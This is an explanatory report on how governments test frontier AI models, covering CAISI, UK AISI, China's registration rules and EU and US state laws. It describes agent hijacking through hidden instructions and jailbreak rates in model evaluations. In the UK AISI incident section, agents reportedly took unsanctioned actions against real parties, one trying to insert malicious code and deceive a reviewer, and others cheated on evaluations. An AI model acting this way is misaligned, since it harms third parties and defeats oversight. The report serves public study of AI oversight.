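CAISI continued testing under the 2024 agreement. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with a known type of attack could have taken over the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

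### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known work of 2025 was its evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had surprised the industry in January with R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). On 30 September, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST described the comparison in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), some of them public and others that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

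The largest differences were in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while doing another task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and handed over passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models in a test of 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to i-HLS.

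Lutnick said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". CAISI was more careful, and MeriTalk quoted its warnings that the measurements had methodological limitations and that including a model was not a claim that it was superior "on any specific task or in general". The capability scores were also closer than Lutnick's words suggest. CAISI listed them again in December 2025 in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI.

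| Benchmark (% of tasks solved) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
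| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was well behind in cyber-attacks and a little behind in knowledge. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six. CAISI accurately stated that the best American model won on almost every test, but it compared DeepSeek with whichever American model did best on each one.

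Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek industrial policy dressed up as security research. Hartford makes open models with few restrictions, so he has a stake. He pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models. He accused CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy of the model, which doesn't. He also complained that nobody could reproduce results from private benchmarks, that CAISI had left out other open models such as Meta's Llama, and that it had tested Chinese models for Chinese bias without testing American models for American bias.

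The complaint about bias is fair, and so is the distinction between the app and the downloadable model. The complaint about missing comparisons is weaker because the report included gpt-oss. Private benchmarks do require readers to trust CAISI, but they are useful because a developer can train a model on public questions or report only the tests on which the model does well.

In a later evaluation, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro model about eight months behind American models, while DeepSeek's own figures showed it to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. It combined the results using a method from school testing that gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty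 matches its capability. CAISI converted the capabilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. By this estimate, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance.

CAISI also published results that did not help American sales. In 2025 it found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was even more favourable to a Chinese model. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and its cyber capabilities matched those of an American model only four months older. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked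 on it. However, it never refused in ten tests that asked it to help write working software attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

These tests therefore serve safety as well as trade policy. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a hospital choosing software needs to know whether an email can hijack it, whichever country it comes from. The figures on prices, downloads and the American lead are mainly of commercial interest. Politicians also used the security findings for trade purposes. Representative Darin LaHood hoped they would help his effort to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The think tank CSET had already interpreted the Action Plan's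 instruction to test Chinese models as a response to the models' growing popularity.

A better test of CAISI's motives is whether it publishes equally detailed reports when an American model does badly. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July 2026 but cites a share valuation from 17 July, so CAISI evidently released it after White House officials told it in June to stop publishing assessments. If that instruction exempted only assessments of Chinese models, the public would see the government's findings on those models but would have to rely on American developers' own claims about theirs.

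### The Energy Department's part

Answering some questions about AI requires secret information that CAISI doesn't have. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency within the Energy Department, maintains the American nuclear arsenal. It had been testing Anthropic's models for about a year when, in August 2025, the two announced a program, called a classifier, that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and worrying ones.

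Anthropic had explained that nuclear information was too sensitive for a private company to assess its dangers alone, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the NNSA used its year of tests to list signs that a conversation might be dangerous. The list was used to build a classifier, which its makers tested on more than 300 invented prompts to avoid using customers' private conversations. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

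Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing and said the classifier was already running on some conversations with Claude. This is encouraging, but comes from a small test on artificial examples. Almost everyone who asks about uranium is a student, a journalist or just curious. If ten conversations in a million were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations alongside the ten dangerous ones. A test with 300 prompts can hardly distinguish a 1% false-alarm rate from a much lower one.

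Outsiders could not check much of this. They could read Anthropic's description and try their own prompts on Claude, but without the NNSA's list they couldn't tell whether the classifier was looking for the right things. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the promise behind the classifier "security theater". She argued that a model can only repeat what was in its training data, so a classifier achieves nothing if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. That seems too strong, because a model might also help someone find and combine public information. But only the NNSA could judge how useful such help would be, and it could not explain its judgement in public without revealing some of the secret.

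In this project, a state body supplied the danger threshold and a company applied it, which is rare. Anthropic kept control of the model and decided what to do about flagged conversations. It also promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association.

The Energy Department's interest in AI extended far beyond nuclear safety. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He ordered the department to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers would train scientific models and use AI agents to automate parts of their work. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The department came to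 rely on these companies for its main scientific project while its nuclear experts were checking the same industry's models for dangers.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Energy Department inherited much of its nuclear work from an agency that Congress broke up over a similar conflict. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a private nuclear power industry while also licensing its reactors and protecting the public from them. The AEC also built the country's nuclear weapons.

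The conflict showed as early as 1956, when a group of electricity companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, later named Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own committee of safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC withheld the report and issued a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the company could settle the open questions before it applied to operate the plant. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the committee to publish its advice on licence applications. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Five years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though without harming the public.

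By the early 1970s the argument had moved to emergency cooling, the backup system meant to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant. At long public hearings beginning in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the evidence for the AEC's safety rules. The AEC was paying for the research, promoting the reactors and judging the results, so even its sound decisions were hard to trust.

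The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and weapons and the promotion of nuclear power to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office so that it would not have to depend on the agency that promoted nuclear power for evidence.

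The split removed the formal conflict, but most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory side and kept their old habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the NRC still had some of the AEC's promotional attitudes and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. By contrast, later critics argued that an agency responsible only for safety delays too much, because it gets the blame for accidents but no credit for useful power stations. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to write into its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

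Like the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), CAISI was given the job of both promoting an industry and inspecting it, but the AEC could refuse a licence and CAISI cannot. Splitting CAISI in two would make the tester more independent but give it no more power over releases. The AEC also ran laboratories with expertise in reactors, whereas a separate AI inspector would still need the companies' help and could drift towards their views even without a duty to promote the industry. A reactor stays in one place, so an inspector can return to it and shut it down, which nobody can do with an open-weight model after its release.

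The Detroit case is the closest parallel to CAISI because the damage there came from officials' ability to withhold unwelcome safety advice. Congress dealt with that in a year by requiring publication, and took another seventeen years to split the agency. Congress could require CAISI to publish its findings, except for dangerous details, without creating a new body. Readers could then compare the scientists' findings with the Commerce Secretary's statements about them, as they could with the DeepSeek evaluation.

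## Britain and China: two other ways of dividing the work, 2023 to 2026

Britain's testing institute kept publishing its findings about American models in the summer of 2026, after White House officials had told CAISI to stop. The British institute has no legal power over the companies that build those models. Chinese law gives officials power over releases, and companies must register many AI services with the state before the public can use them. But Chinese officials look mainly for forbidden content, and much less for the dangers the British testers study.

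### How Britain got access without a law

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Two months later Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give it early or priority access to their models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) that November, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could test for some national security threats because those tests required very sensitive knowledge.

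The companies' promises were loose. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but in April Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given it their next models. The joint tests with the Americans followed that autumn. By August 2026 the institute had voluntary agreements for early access with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to the journalist Paul Sandle.

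Some of this access goes well beyond what customers get. For work on safeguards in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI non-public tools and details of how their protections worked. In cyber tests, the institute can switch off the developers' filters. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that frontier developers run inside their own companies. A tester with a court order might learn less, because an unwilling company can hand over the model without explaining it.

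In return, the companies get free testing by specialists and probably a government with less reason to legislate. They also choose who gets access to their models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That was a sign of trust, but Anthropic could have excluded Britain, as it did every other foreign government.

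Access may now depend on the US government too. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a minister confirmed the institute was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The Cabinet Office did not explain what part the US government had played.

### Budget, staff and place in government

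UK AISI has put its regular funding at £66 million a year, several times what Congress gave its American counterpart in 2024. The budget of October 2026 added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers have also cited £500 million, but that covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing.

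Several of its senior scientists came from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, came from OpenAI. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who became a research director, had also worked at DeepMind. These are the best-known cases, and there seems to be no public count of senior staff by former employer. The directors came from government. Adam Beaumont, who led the institute in 2025, had worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, director by September 2026, had advised Sunak on AI.

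In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the science and technology department that housed UK AISI. The Cabinet Office took over the institute, along with AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The testers are now closer to the prime minister, so a warning can reach him more easily. But they also share a department with officials whose job is to expand the use of AI, which creates a milder version of the conflict inside the old Atomic Energy Commission.

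The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had already renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, in the same week as JD Vance's speech in Paris. He said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

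Some researchers feared that "security" would push out the study of models that escape human control. Kyle wrote to Parliament that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and the institute continued to study both the models' own behavior and ways to control it. In 2025 it published a test of whether models could copy themselves without help. By February 2026 it and its partners had raised £27 million for alignment research and chosen 60 projects. It also kept some subjects that have little to do with security, such as whether chatbots flatter their users. Kyle did not ask it to defend domestic companies against foreign regulation, a task CAISI was later given.

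### What the institute publishes and withholds

UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its cyber testing includes 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as breaking codes and finding flaws in software. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time on the expert-level tasks, compared with 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the institute tested soon afterwards. The older GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time.

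The other part uses simulated networks and is closer to a real attack. In a 32-step break-in at an imaginary company, GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in two of ten attempts. Only Mythos Preview had done so before. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%, so the result shows that GPT-5.5 can complete the break-in but gives only a rough idea of how often. The institute also reported in July 2026 that giving agents more computing power for a task changes how capable they appear.

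Later that month, one of these tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise comparing two simulated networks, in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

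| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table does not establish a rate of one in five for Mythos 5, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. The test was also faulty, because in a number of runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

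The institute acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. Because it had no live monitoring of the test, its security team did not notice the actions, which began on 25 July, until 28 July. It then shut everything down within an hour. A week earlier, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted other affected parties. It also planned an outside review by METR, but the scope of the review was still under discussion. In October it published accounts of its security changes and of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

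Nobody outside the institute could have forced it to do any of this. It deserves credit for its openness, and CAISI had no comparable freedom to publish that summer, but Parliament had little control over the institute. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier had been confirmed only that week.

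After the incident, UK AISI studied the question in a simulation. It gave tasks to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and counted how often the model attacked software suppliers outside the task. On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, the institute reported that it did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

The institute discloses much less about biology. In May 2024 it published results for five models but identified them by colour instead of name, and it withheld its biology results from that year's joint tests. Its biology publications of October 2026 deal with specialist models and methods, including whether removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models makes them safer. Readers can therefore compare named models on their hacking ability but not on how much they could help someone make a pathogen. The institute also shares findings with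 companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

### The argument over legal powers

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and ministers then talked of giving the institute a basis in law. MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* later reported the minister's statement that the voluntary arrangement might stay. No bill to introduce the binding rules or give the institute a legal basis had appeared by the end of November 2026.

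Pressure for a law grew in the summer of 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed a regulator that could set conditions for release, step in when a model caused harm and compel companies to hand over models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, took evidence from Google, Microsoft, Meta and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 14 September, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, it called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Its inquiry covered how all kinds of AI affect people's rights, so the law it proposed would apply to far more than frontier models.

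Two months later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the narrower case in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the state and the company disagree about a model's safety. The lack of guaranteed action matters most, because UK AISI can only warn.

The committee wanted ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI to supply the evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Keeping the regulator separate from UK AISI makes sense because engineers will speak less freely to a tester who can fine their employer,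 though they would still be somewhat less candid if the tester's evidence led to fines.

A harder objection is that most frontier developers are in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but it could hardly pause training in California or recall an open-weight model from the internet. Google DeepMind would be easier to regulate because its headquarters are in London. If Britain demanded early access, a company might also release its product there late or not at all. A duty to report incidents would be useful even if Britain could never stop a training run.

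The government has moved partway towards legislation. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", and the Cabinet Office said it would explore adding AI risks, including loss of human control, to a cyber security bill already before Parliament, and would look at the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. That bill mainly places duties on essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, and on the data centres and IT firms that support them. This is far from giving the state power to decide whether a developer may release a model.

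On 29 November the institute's directors warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham had the letter published and told MPs the next day that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, promised to pass the cyber bill and proposed an international agreement for 2027. He did not announce a bill on frontier models.

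### China's registration system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The lead body is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and answers to the Communist Party's leadership. Under Article 17, anyone offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials interpret this broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots.

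China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require a company to register within ten working days of launching a service, giving its name, the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment. For generative AI, the CAC added a second, stricter procedure that works much like a licence. Before launch, the company applies to the CAC's provincial office and submits a safety report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the model, and the national office makes the final decision. Products built on a model that has already passed go through a simpler registration.

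In China, the company tests its own model first, using thresholds that the state sets. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cyber security standards committee issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks and sets the pass marks. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

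The 31 risks cover subversion and other breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. In an October 2023 draft, the committee also asked developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make chemical weapons, but set no pass mark for any of these. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others with batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping.

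The CAC can therefore keep a chatbot from the Chinese public until it passes, a power UK AISI lacks. It reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the stricter procedure by the end of 2024. It publishes their names but not their test results, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly a model passed or how many failed. Passing is also little evidence that a model is safe from the dangers that Western safety frameworks cover. DeepSeek operates under these rules, yet CAISI found even its most secure model far easier to jailbreak than American models.

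The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a dangerous model and run it internally without going through the procedure, much as in Britain. The rules were written for online services and fit open-weight models poorly, because foreigners can download a model without using any service in China. Foreign governments can also download these models and test them without anyone's cooperation. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

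### Safety bodies and company staff in China

China has no single equivalent of UK AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, is a network of existing organisations. They include Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that the association's main roles were to represent China in international discussions and to advise the government. The association did not appear to test models itself, and it has no known power to approve or block them.

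Its members do the technical work. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. Alongside it, the laboratory published tests of recent Chinese and foreign models. The researchers set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber-attacks. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The methods are similar to those of Western testers, but the laboratory also builds its own models, and the CAC does not have to act on the laboratory's findings.

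Evidence about safety staff inside Chinese companies is thin. In December 2024, 17 firms, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to organise safety teams and to test their models before release by attacking them. Outsiders have little way to check how many people these teams employ or whether they can delay a launch. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a "safety team" may be mostly people who filter content for the CAC.

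Published documents help only a little. DeepSeek included safety tests with its paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades in its AI Safety Index, which relies heavily on what companies disclose. A low grade may therefore reflect weak safety work, or work that the company reports to officials but not to the public. No Chinese safety researcher is known to have resigned and criticised an employer as Jan Leike did, but this is poor evidence that researchers are content, because critics of companies and officials face far greater risks in China than in California.

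## Laws that turn company safety frameworks into duties, 2025 and 2026

The European Union and three American states wrote safety frameworks into their rules for the largest AI developers while British ministers were still deciding whether to legislate. Company safety teams had invented these documents. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish similar ones at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A company that breaks such a promise loses some credibility, but under the new laws it may also be fined. Each law still leaves the company to write most of its own framework.

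### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which came out on 10 July 2025.

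The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. But in the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act.

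Under that chapter, a signatory's framework must define risk tiers, justify them, and describe the safeguards each one requires. The company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to go ahead. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, within five business days of settling it. Each year it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, treated these frameworks as the companies' existing ones under another name and listed four dangers that every signatory must cover: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks,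 loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Before release, the company also sends the AI Office a model report on the risks it found, how it analysed them and what it did about them, as the law firm BCLP explains. The report resembles a system card, but it is written for a regulator that can ask for more information. The company doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless their model is comparably safe to one that has already passed, or they made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Few organisations can do this testing, so the second exception could apply quite often. Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. An early, unreliable copy of the model had hampered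 the joint government tests of o1 in 2024.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It must keep its safety records for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only when publication is needed to reduce risk, so much of what the AI Office learns is not made public.

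By August 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not on the list either. These companies must still obey the Act if they offer such models in Europe, but they have to find their own way to show that they comply.

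For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or have experts test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may begin with an informal exchange. A formal request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and false or misleading answers can lead to a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

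The Commission has more legal power over frontier models than any other Western body described so far, but it may lack the staff to use it. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They said UK AISI, "which does not even have regulation to enforce", recruits better because it pays technical staff more and hires them faster. They had assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold. A small office could then spend much of its time on models far from the frontier.

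### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It mostly requires companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to follow the practices they describe.

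SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must include the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and cover the risks of using models inside the company.

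The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition covers the outcomes a company should prevent, but doesn't specify which test scores should cause concern.

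Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its best model. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of internal use. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request and gets only an annual anonymised summary. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

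New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) began as a stronger law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the ban with California's approach. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster found that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation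 and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to the AI Law Wiki.

New York's law kept some provisions that California's lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise it and can write further rules. The original bill would have let the attorney general read unredacted safety plans, but under the final one developers send their reports to the new office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

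Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law uses the same template and $500 million revenue threshold, but large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits start in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no comparable audit requirement in California or New York. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fines are the same as in New York.

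| | EU (AI Act and code) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Company; outside evaluators, with exceptions; Commission if it chooses | Company | Company | Company; auditor checks compliance from 2028 |
| Who sets the danger threshold? | Company, which must justify it to the AI Office | Company | Company | Company |
| Who decides on release? | Company; Commission can restrict or recall | Company | Company | Company |
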